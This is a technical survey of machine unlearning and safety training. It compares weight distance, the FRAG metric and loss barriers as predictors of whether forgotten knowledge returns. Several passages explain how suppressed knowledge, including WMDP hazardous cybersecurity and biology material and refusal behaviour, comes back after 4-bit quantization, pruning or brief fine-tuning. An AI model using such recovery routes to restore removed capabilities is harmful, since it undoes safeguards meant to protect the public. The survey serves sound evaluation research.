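Random noise can move a model's weights a long way with little effect on its accuracy. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5 14B, which make up most of the model. The noisy model ended up at a distance of 404 from the original, and its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3 to 56.2 percent. The unlearning method RMU moved the same model by only 26, about a fifteenth as far, but cut accuracy to 47.9 percent, a drop about five times as large.

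The most relevant comparison is the distance from the original model to a reference model fine-tuned only on the data to be kept. Chen and colleagues measured this distance using TOFU's invented authors and found it was 2.8 to 3.3 for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.8 to 5.3 for the 3B version. Three common unlearning methods, GradDiff, negative preference optimization (NPO) and RMU, moved the 1B model by 0.3 to 1.3 and the 3B model by 0.5 to 3.1, well short of the reference distances. But two separate fine-tuning runs would probably end up some distance apart even if they used the same data, so the reference distance isn't a threshold for successful removal.

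### How many weights post-training changes

An update can be short because every weight moved slightly or because only a few weights moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many weights stayed the same in published models. After reinforcement learning or preference tuning, which trains a model to favor some answers over others, 68.5 to 96 percent of weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 percent of its base model's weights through about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, so a large change in behavior can come from changing a small share of the weights.

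Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread about evenly across almost all layers. The updates also had nearly full rank, meaning that they could not be compressed into changes along a few directions. The researchers attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. A model that trains on text close to what it already writes needs little adjustment, whatever the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left about 90 percent of weights unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged. Knowing that safety training used reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to tell how many weights it changed.

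These percentages also depend on how computers store numbers. Most language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. Near 1 the gap is about 0.008, and near 0.01 it is about 0.00006. A change smaller than the gap may leave the stored value unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that a single reinforcement learning step left more than 99.4 percent of the stored weights unchanged, even though the training software kept a more precise copy that accumulated the small changes.

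Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 96 percent of one model's weights were unchanged, but a much stricter cutoff gave 72 percent. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. They still found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate enough for small updates to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. They conclude that reinforcement learning favors certain regions of the weights and that rounding hides the small changes elsewhere. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues.

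Most of this work concerns mathematics, coding and general preferences rather than refusals. The closest result on harmful output comes from *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which compares three ways of making a language model less toxic. All three changed later layers more than earlier ones. The paper's own method, REPO, acts directly on the hidden activations of the last block. It moved the weights much further than NPO or the standard preference-tuning method, DPO, and its model resisted relearning much better. This fits the idea that moving the weights further protects against relearning, but REPO also differs from the other two in what it trains the model to do.

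### Undoing unlearning by rounding

Small changes have a practical weakness, which is that compressing the model can erase them. Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of allowed values so that it takes less memory. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, analyze, the allowed values are multiples of a step $\Delta$:

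$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a group of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, and with 8 bits it is 0.00625. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.23 to 0.235, both values round to 0.2 in 4 bits, and the change is gone. In 8 bits they round to 0.23125 and 0.2375, so the change survives.

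*QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method meant to survive quantization, points out that a change smaller than half a step has a significant chance of vanishing. If the original weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of size $\delta < \Delta$ crosses a boundary with probability $\delta/\Delta$. In the example, that probability is 5 percent with 4 bits and 80 percent with 8 bits. When nearly all the changes vanish, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original.

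Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, with news articles and the Harry Potter novels as the material to forget. When the unlearning method included some protection for general ability, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. The table gives the results for one method, gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps outputs on retained material close to the original model's. The first score measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the actual text, and the second measures how well it answers questions about material it was supposed to keep.

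| Model | Recall of the novels, full precision | Recall, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

The reference model's recall stayed low, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of the novels. The unlearned model's retained knowledge improved because rounding reversed both the unlearning and its collateral damage. A developer who checked only general performance after compression would have seen only the improvement.

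Pruning, another way to shrink a model, sets the smallest weights to zero. This can also bring back forgotten knowledge if much of the change from unlearning was in those weights.

Zhang and colleagues attribute recovery after quantization to small weight updates during unlearning. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model, whereas Llama 3 8B was pretrained with a peak rate of 0.0003. Raising the learning rate for unlearning, and changing only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, largely prevented the recovery. In one case it also reduced the model's scores on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge to almost zero.

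Quantization has an advantage over relearning as a test for hidden knowledge because it doesn't use any training data that could teach the model the answers. If forgotten text comes back after quantization, and the reference model shows no such effect, the text was still in the weights. A negative result is much weaker evidence. The model trained with plain gradient ascent scored zero on recall before and after quantization, but it was broken and also scored zero on retained knowledge.

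### Forgotten images that came back without retraining on them

The main evidence that distance predicts relearning comes from experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues on unlearning in image classifiers. Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 of those images, either all airplanes or a mixture of classes.

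A classifier will recognize a typical picture of an airplane even if it never trained on that picture, so its accuracy on typical pictures can't show whether it trained on them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose atypical images, which classifiers tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. They trained a reference model from the same random starting weights but without the forget set, and it classified slightly less than half of the atypical airplanes correctly.

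Several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, SCRUB and random relabeling, reduced accuracy on the forget set to about the same level. SCRUB pushes the classifier's output probabilities on the forget set away from those of the original model, and random relabeling trains the classifier on random labels for the forgotten images. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model for ten more passes over the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes returned to nearly 100 percent for these methods. The reference model stayed just below 50 percent, so the unlearned models must have kept information about these images that the retain set doesn't provide.

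A simple privacy test, which uses the loss on an image to predict whether the classifier had trained on it, did little better than chance for SCRUB and circuit breaking, so it did not reveal that the forgotten images could be recovered. Recovery was weaker when relearning used test images that the original model had never seen instead of the retain set, possibly because the original model had already fit the retain set very well, so more training on those images pulls a nearby model back toward the original weights.

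To find out why some methods did better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured each unlearned model's distance from the original. SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabeling had moved the weights only a little, while methods that resisted relearning better had moved them further. One of the more resistant methods, catastrophic forgetting, continues training on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. The researchers also looked for loss barriers and found a high one between the original and the reference model. The more resistant methods also produced barriers, but SCRUB produced none.

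They then built three methods to push the models apart. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg directly rewards distance from the original while keeping the retain loss low. Models trained with either method resisted relearning much better than those trained with earlier methods. The third method, CBFT, which creates a large barrier but little distance, did worse on CIFAR-10 but did well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

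Across the methods tested, those most resistant to relearning had the lowest test accuracy. A classifier that had undergone only one pass of catastrophic forgetting, and still recognized every image it was meant to forget, scored 93.8 percent on test images. After 100 passes of Weight Distortion, test accuracy was 86.0 percent. Relearning on the retain set raised it to 89.6 percent and also raised accuracy on the forgotten airplanes from 46 to 59 percent, so a trace of the forgotten images may have survived even this method. Weight Distortion did work quickly. After a single pass, relearning brought accuracy on the forgotten images back to only 61 percent, compared with almost 100 percent for catastrophic forgetting.

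The methods that moved the weights furthest also did the most damage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of damage. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, doubling the distance to the minimum adds only a fixed number of training steps. Weight Dist Reg also lost its resistance when the researchers applied it with the same settings to ResNet-34, a network about twice as large. They think the settings may have been wrong for the larger network, but a developer would face the same problem with every new model.

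Quantizing these classifiers did not restore their accuracy on the forgotten images, which stayed low as the researchers reduced the precision, until the whole model collapsed at around 8 bits. Yet SCRUB's classifier recovered almost completely after a little training, so resistance to quantization does not guarantee resistance to relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because they have so many more weights, each of which needs to change only slightly.

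### Equal distances, different recovery

Chen and colleagues tested whether distance predicts relearning in language models. They used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, with TOFU's invented authors as the material to forget. They measured knowledge by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is $1-5/20=0.75$. A score near zero means the model can't complete the answer even when given most of it.

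The table shows results for the 3B model, averaged over forget sets with 1, 5 and 10 percent of the authors. Relearning was one training pass over either the retain set alone or the forget and retain sets together. The two pruning methods suppress knowledge by setting weights to zero. Selective pruning removes whole neurons that are more active on the forget set, and Forget-Retain Pruning, the paper's own method, removes individual weights. Utility is a combined score for performance on material the model should still know.

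| Model | Distance | Utility | Extraction strength before relearning | After retain set | After forget and retain sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.0 | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 1.506 | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 1.488 | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.589 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 182.2 | 0.499 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 |

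On average, NPO and RMU moved the model almost equally far and left it with the same utility. Before relearning, the RMU model appeared to have forgotten slightly more. After training on the forget and retain sets, its extraction strength was 0.755, against 0.281 for the NPO model. On the two larger forget sets, RMU had moved the model further than NPO, so a shorter distance doesn't explain why the knowledge came back far more strongly after RMU.

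The difference appears only when the training data include the forgotten facts. After training on the retain set alone, the two models scored 0.123 and 0.108. This matches the earlier finding that RMU holds up relatively well after training on unrelated data but poorly after training on the forget set, two outcomes that a single distance can't predict.

The other rows fit just as poorly with the idea that moving the weights farther makes recovery weaker. Selective pruning moved the model more than a hundred times as far as NPO, yet the knowledge came back more strongly. The reference model was only 5 units away, but its extraction strength hardly rose because it had never learned the facts.

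### Measuring where the weights moved

Chen and colleagues argue that the location of the changes matters more than their size. Their measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), first estimates how much each weight matters for each set. Let $W_{ij}$ be an original weight that multiplies input $j$ of a layer, and let $x_j^{f}$ and $x_j^{r}$ be the typical size of that input on forget-set and retain-set text. The two importance scores are

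$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+c},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+c},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight has a high $F$ if it is large and its input is much more active on the forget set. With $D_{ij}=(\Delta W_{ij})^2$ as the squared change to each weight,

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the largest changes are in the most important weights and close to 0 when they are in other weights. FRAG is therefore high when unlearning changed only the weights that matter mainly for the forget set.

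In a linear layer, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to input $j$. If that input is close to zero on the retain set, training on the retain set barely changes the weight, so the change made by unlearning remains. This argument is weaker when the training data include the forget set, because those inputs become active again. The main comparison used both sets because this is the harder case.

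Chen and colleagues ranked 30 models that still worked after unlearning by FRAG, by distance, and by how much extraction strength rose during relearning. The models came from five unlearning methods, three forget sets and two model sizes. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1, with the highest-scoring model recovering least. FRAG had a correlation of −0.78 and distance −0.36. Without the models made by Forget-Retain Pruning, which the researchers designed on the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. With those models still excluded, distance had a slightly positive correlation among the 3B models, the opposite of what a predictor of resistance should show. Computing FRAG took 25 seconds for a 1B model, while the shortest relearning run took about half an hour.

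FRAG is still a coarse measure. It gives the two pruning methods far higher scores than GradDiff, NPO and RMU, which change nearly all the weights a little, and much of its correlation probably comes from this split. It distinguishes poorly among the latter three. Multiplied by 100, its average scores for the 3B pair were 0.002 for NPO and 0.007 for RMU, so FRAG, too, ranked them in the wrong order. On Qwen2.5 14B, random noise scored higher than RMU, although the noise caused almost no forgetting. Either measure would be of little help to an evaluator choosing between two ordinary unlearning methods.

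Forget-Retain Pruning does better than the other methods in the table, but it reduces the model's ability a good deal. Its utility on the 3B model was 0.499, against about 0.66 for NPO and RMU. On Qwen2.5 14B it lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. Lost ability doesn't account for all of its resistance. At similar utility on the 1B model, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times less than with RMU. At nearly equal distances, extraction strength also rose less than half as much as with selective pruning, though Forget-Retain Pruning had lower utility there.

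It did not remove the knowledge either. After ten passes over the forget and retain sets, extraction strength in the 1B model was 0.752, compared with 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The reference model, learning the facts for the first time, reached only 0.365. The comparison also used only invented facts that the models had learned by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Neither distance nor FRAG has had a comparable test on refusals.

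The loss barrier, the other predictor from the image classifiers, was even less informative. Chen and colleagues found no barrier between the original 1B model and any of 42 versions made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or Forget-Retain Pruning, even though these methods differ widely in how much knowledge returns.

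## Checking whether two models are joined by a low-loss path

Unlearned models can all have a flat path to the original and still differ in how much knowledge returns, so an evaluator needs to know what a flat path shows and what a barrier would mean. Checking for a flat path takes more compute than measuring weight distance because it involves running a few dozen mixtures of the two models' weights, but it needs no training unless the straight path has a barrier.

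### Scoring the straight line

The evaluator mixes the two models at evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and scores every mixture. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used 30 values, and Cheng and Amiri used 16. With 16 values, neighboring mixtures are one fifteenth of the path apart, so the check could miss a narrower rise in loss. Many image classifiers also have batch normalization layers, which store running averages of the network's activations. A mixture with unsuitable averages can perform badly for that reason alone. Siddiqui and colleagues mixed the averages along with the weights.

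Each mixture needs at least three scores: one for the material the model should keep, one for the suppressed behavior, and one for general ability. In symbols, the excess loss at a point on the path between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$e(\alpha)=L(\theta(\alpha))-\big[(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)+\alpha L(\theta_B)\big].$$

The maximum and mean barriers are then

$$B_{\max}=\max_{\alpha}\,e(\alpha),\qquad B_{\text{mean}}=\int_0^1\max\big(e(\alpha),0\big)\,d\alpha.$$

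The maximum barrier is the height of the worst point on the path, while the mean barrier also depends on how much of the path has raised loss. A triangular hump 0.8 high has a mean barrier of 0.4 if it spans the whole path, but only 0.08 if it spans a fifth of it.

Small barriers can be noise. Frankle and colleagues ignored any rise in error below 2 percentage points and averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order. Someone with only one original model and one suppressed model can't average like this, so a barrier of a few points is weak evidence that the two are separated.

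Differences in the score must also be meaningful. TOFU's main forgetting score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with the reference model's. Any value above 0.05 counts as success, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 partway along a path would not be a barrier in any useful sense.

### Training a curve when the line fails

If the straight line has a barrier, a bent path may still avoid it. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, showed how to find one by training a single extra set of weights. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the two models and $\theta$ the extra set. The path is

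$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The curve is at the first model when $t=0$ and at the second when $t=1$. Halfway along, it is at $\tfrac14w_1+\tfrac12\theta+\tfrac14w_2$, so it bends toward $\theta$ without passing through it. If $\theta$ starts exactly halfway between the two models, the curve starts as a straight line.

Training leaves $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed. Each step draws a random $t$ between 0 and 1, runs the network with weights $\phi(t)$ on some data, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\theta$ is the network's gradient at $\phi(t)$ multiplied by $2t(1-t)$, so points near the middle of the path have the most influence. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve. A simpler variant uses two straight segments that meet at $\theta$, so $\theta$ then lies on the path.

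Garipov and colleagues trained curves between pairs of image classifiers that had started from different random weights. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the error on CIFAR-10 test images reached 90 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The highest errors on the straight lines for two other network designs were 80 and 66 percent. Along the trained curves, the error was nearly constant. Draxler and colleagues independently found similar curves at about the same time, using a different method.

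Low-loss curves are easy to find, so finding one between two models is poor evidence that they have anything in common. When Garipov and colleagues trained two bent paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, the bends ended up 29.6 apart, compared with 50 between the networks themselves, so there are many low-loss routes. Lubana and colleagues argue that, given enough spare weights, a low-loss path exists even between two models that make their predictions in completely different ways.

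Failing to find a low-loss path is weak evidence that none exists. With an unlearning method called Bad Teacher, Cheng and Amiri found flat straight lines between pairs of image classifiers and between pairs of text classifiers, but could not train a flat curve. The formula for the curve includes the straight line as a special case, so a flat curve existed but training did not find it.

The result also depends on the data used to train the curve. A curve trained only to keep the retain loss low can pass through models that remember the forget set.

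### Models that share a starting point

Because low-loss curves connect almost any two trained networks, later work concentrated on straight lines. Frankle and colleagues studied how early training determines which basin a network ends up in. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they split the copies at the very start, mixtures of the finished networks did no better than guessing, except in the smallest network they tried. For a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the copies ended up linearly connected if the split came after just 3 percent of training. For a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the split had to come after 20 percent. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with full-length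 training after the split and got the same result.

Safety training and unlearning start from a finished model, long past this point, so we should expect a flat path between the original and suppressed models. Finding one is only mildly informative, and a barrier would be more surprising.

The same experiment suggests that the barrier between Siddiqui and colleagues' original classifier and their reference model may be unrelated to the missing images. Two networks that start from the same weights and train on the same images in different orders usually end up with a barrier between them too.

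Models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights usually end up in the same basin, but not always. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found no barrier between such models, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either model. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint for tasks such as recognizing paraphrases fell into a few separate basins. Models in the same basin tended to generalize in the same way to unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

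### Barriers that come from numbering

Two networks can be identical in everything but the order of their hidden units and still have a barrier between them. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x),$$

which always equals $x$. Swapping the units changes every weight but not the output. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights go from $1$ to $-1$, and the second unit's go from $-1$ to $1$. If one averages the two versions, all four weights become zero, and the mixture outputs 0 whatever the input.

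Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers between separately trained networks arise mainly because the networks order their units differently, and that renumbering one network's units to match the other's would remove the barriers. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms for doing this, which removed the barrier between large image classifiers in seconds to minutes. The algorithms did not work for narrow networks, and according to Kiss and colleagues, they worked only in networks that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual and used a particular kind of normalization. Later researchers extended the approach to other kinds of network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended it to transformers, which required other output-preserving changes in addition to renumbering.

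An evaluator has to consider false barriers when comparing separately trained models, including a reference model trained from scratch. They are unlikely between an original model and its suppressed version, because units normally keep their numbers during fine-tuning. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* provides some direct evidence. It applied an alignment method from *Git Re-Basin* to its fine-tuned language models, and the best match left every unit where it was. The barriers it found are therefore probably real, although a better search might still find a renumbering that removes them.

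### Mixing base and chat models

Merging combines several trained models into one, and it relies on the mixture still working. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, includes Frankle and colleagues' result among its foundations. Mixing a chat model with the base model it came from also gives some information about safety training. However, the base model is only a rough stand-in for the original model, because the chat model learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation as well as to refuse.

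Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, interpolated between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and gave each mixture 80 harmful requests. They counted a request as refused if the answer contained typical refusal phrases. The chat model refused far more requests than the base model, and the mixtures closest to the chat model refused just as often as it did. This surprised the researchers, because the ease of undoing safety training had suggested that any change to an aligned model's weights might make it less safe. They found a similar flat region when they moved away from the chat model in random directions.

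The prompt format can also make results along a path misleading. When Peng and colleagues prompted the base model in the chat model's format, it sometimes repeated the safety instructions that the format includes, and the phrase detector counted these as refusals. They therefore scored the path in both formats. Comparing a base and a chat model in only one format risks mistaking an effect of the format for a difference between the models.

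Interpolation moves every weight by the same fraction of its total change. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead copies chosen weight matrices from a safety-trained model into its unaligned counterpart. In two pairs of models and on four benchmarks, copying the feed-forward layers restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers. Feed-forward layers usually contain more weights, so some of the advantage could come from copying more of the model. But copying more did not always help. The effect of copying one block depended on which others were copied with it, and a selected subset of feed-forward layers gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than all of them. Refusal evidently doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of the safety update a model contains, and a plot of refusal against $\alpha$ alone would not show this.

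With $\alpha$ above 1, the interpolation formula extrapolates past the safety-trained model. *LoX* (2025) uses a restricted form of this extrapolation to make refusals more resistant to fine-tuning. It maps the success rate of harmful requests over a plane. One axis is the direction of extrapolation, and the other is the average direction in which fine-tuning moved the ordinary and extrapolated models. The map shows the effect of combining the two movements, which a plot along a single line can't show.

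These experiments all measure refusals, so they don't test whether safety training removed the ability to answer. A model's refusal rate can change even if its knowledge of the answers doesn't.

### Barriers and shared mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues offer a reason to think that barriers reflect how models work internally. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. If replacing the background of a photograph lowers one classifier's accuracy but not another's, the two use different mechanisms, even if they are equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

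To create classifiers that relied on different cues, the researchers added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a position that revealed the class. Classifiers trained on these pictures learned to look for the box, while those trained on the plain pictures ignored it. The researchers easily found low-loss curves between the two kinds of classifier, but the loss barrier on the straight line between them remained even after renumbering the units. No path they tried also kept the loss low on all the altered versions of the pictures.

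They then fine-tuned the box-dependent classifiers on clean pictures for 100 passes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and continued to rely on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the fine-tuned model relied on the box much less. When every picture in the original training set had a box, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a change of mechanism, because the original model had learned nothing else that could help it with clean pictures.

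Lubana and colleagues conjecture from results like these that two models with no low-loss straight path between them, even after renumbering, must use different mechanisms. They prove a version of this for a simplified problem and a network with one hidden layer.

Their training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), trains the model on clean pictures with two additions to the objective. One raises the loss on the straight line back to the original model, and the other pulls together the model's internal representations of boxed and clean pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for a model whose original training set had boxes on 60 percent of the pictures. Fine-tuning used 2,500 clean pictures, and the ordinary version used a medium learning rate.

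| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box in the position for the right class, different picture | 83.4 | 8.8 |

On clean pictures the two models perform similarly, with ordinary fine-tuning slightly ahead. But a misplaced box sharply lowers the ordinary model's accuracy, and when the box indicates the expected answer but the picture is wrong, that model still gives the expected answer 83 percent of the time. The CBFT model almost entirely ignores the box. When Lubana and colleagues removed either part of the objective, the results got worse. They explain that the barrier leads to some different mechanism and the other part selects the desired one. So when a behavior has been suppressed, a barrier alone doesn't show that the mechanism behind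 it changed.

The conjecture also works in only one direction, from a barrier to different mechanisms. Two models joined by a flat line may still rely on different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a purely linear model, where any mixture of two perfect solutions is also a perfect solution, even if the two rely on different inputs. They expect models with different mechanisms to be linearly connected when the mechanisms are about equally complex.

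Their definition is also limited to the input changes someone thinks to try, and their tests used small image classifiers with artificial cues. The definition concerns how a model reaches an answer rather than whether it can, so a suppressed model could be separated from the original by a loss barrier, use a different mechanism, and still produce the forbidden answer after a little training.

### Paths between unlearned models

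Cheng and Amiri's study is the fullest application of these methods to unlearning. Because the forget loss should stay high while the retain loss stays low, they set two conditions for every point $t$ on a path between unlearned models $\theta_1'$ and $\theta_2'$:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\phi(t))\le(1-t)L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_1')+t\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_2'),$$

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\phi(t))\ge(1-t)L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_1')+t\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_2').$$

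If a path breaks the second condition, a mixture of two models remembers the material better than one would predict from the models themselves.

Cheng and Amiri made both endpoints by unlearning the same original model twice, varying the random seed, the training procedure or the unlearning method. They tested language models on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and classifiers on images, biomedical text, and pairs of images and sentences. Retain scores seldom changed much along a path, so the forget scores are more informative. The table gives the maximum barrier in points, averaged over several forget scores, with the mean barrier in brackets. Both are measured from the worse endpoint.

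| Size of forget set | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 (4.1) | 9.6 (3.0) | 7.5 (2.8) |
| 5% | 8.2 (0.9) | 5.9 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.8) |
| 10% | 2.9 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The barriers shrink as the model and the forget set grow, but Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning also gets worse. They also found smooth paths between models on which gradient ascent, GradDiff or RMU had worked poorly. A small barrier is therefore not a sign of successful unlearning, because two models that both retain the material have no barrier between them if their mixtures retain it too.

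This complicates another of their proposals, to treat smooth paths as a sign that a forget set is easy to unlearn. The maximum barrier was 18.5 on a forget set chosen to be hard and 10.3 on an easy one. But in the table, the smoothest path occurs where unlearning was most difficult. A barrier, or the lack of one, means little without the endpoint scores.

Cheng and Amiri also compared training procedures. Curriculum learning presents the examples in a planned order, and second-order optimization uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. When both endpoints came from the same kind of training, the average maximum barrier was 3.0 or less. It rose to 8.8 when only one endpoint used a curriculum, and to 8.1 when only one used second-order optimization. They conclude that these procedures lead to different basins. The evidence is weak, because the smallest model and forget set in the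 table have a barrier of 18.1 even though the two endpoints differ only in their random seeds.

Privacy leakage swung widely along a path between two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU. This score measures whether someone could tell that the articles were in the training data. Very high and very low scores are both bad, so a mixture of the two models could score well just because it lies between two opposite failures. In a classifier of drug interactions, accuracy on the forget set stayed level along the path, while accuracy on the retain and test sets varied substantially. Choosing a model from such a path by its forget score alone could therefore yield a bad one.

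### The path back to the original model

Developers who have both models can also examine the line from the original model to the unlearned one, where forgetting tends to come late. On MUSE, Cheng and Amiri found that word-for-word recall of the texts fell earlier than the ability to answer questions about them, a pattern they summarize as suppressing first and unlearning later.

The order of changes along the straight line may not be the order in which they happened during training, because training did not necessarily follow that line. Scores on finished answers can also drop suddenly even when the underlying probabilities shift smoothly. The position of the drop is still useful. If forgetting appears only in the last tenth of the path, moving the weights a tenth of the way back restores the behavior, which is strong evidence that the unlearned model was still close to having it. The test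 involves no training, so the model can't learn anything from it. But it does use the original weights, which contain the knowledge, so a return of the behavior near the original end of the path is not evidence that the unlearned model was close to having it.

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. For most unlearning methods, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the path, even where the two models had similar general performance. Of the methods tested, only NPO came close to having a smooth path. They infer that most unlearning methods work through different mechanisms from retraining, and that NPO's mechanism is similar to retraining's.

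Inferring from a barrier that two models work differently fits Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, provided that the barrier isn't caused by how the neurons are numbered. Inferring from a smooth path that the models work alike relies on the converse, which Lubana and colleagues don't claim. *Distance Is Not Enough* gives evidence against reading too much into a smooth path. In its experiments, ten passes of relearning brought back far more of TOFU's forgotten facts in an NPO model than the reference model could learn in the same training. A smooth path from the NPO model to a model that never learned the facts would not have revealed this difference.

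Similar caution applies to comparisons between unlearning methods. On the forget set, smooth paths connected models trained with gradient ascent to models from every other method, which Cheng and Amiri take as a sign of shared mechanisms. But gradient ascent can leave a model that answers almost nothing correctly. Mixing such a model with one that has forgotten the material will probably give another model that fails on it, whether or not the two methods share mechanisms.

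### Smooth paths and unequal relearning

Some researchers use connecting paths to produce better unlearned models. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) searches for a curve of unlearned image classifiers and picks the best classifier on it. Cheng and Amiri took three evenly spaced models from a curve between two unlearned models and averaged their weights with those of the endpoints. On WMDP, the averaged model's accuracy on the forget set was 21.5 percent, against 24.1 for ordinary NPO and 63.7 before unlearning. Guessing gives 25 percent, so neither unlearned model's score is evidence of remaining knowledge, although Cheng and Amiri present the lower score as better forgetting.

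Cheng and Amiri also fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text. The cybersecurity knowledge returned quickly after ordinary NPO but much less in the averaged model, which they attribute to a smoother loss landscape around the average. Whatever the cause, the averaged model, from the middle of the region, responded differently to further training than models at the edge, even though no large loss barriers separated them.

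Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. They unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, using either the whole forget set or a small random sample of it. With NPO, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from about 65 percent to 26 percent with the whole set and to 28 percent with a 5 percent sample, given enough passes over the sample. Forgetting stayed almost constant along the straight line between the weights of the two kinds of model, and Pal and colleagues conclude that both kinds lie in the same basin.

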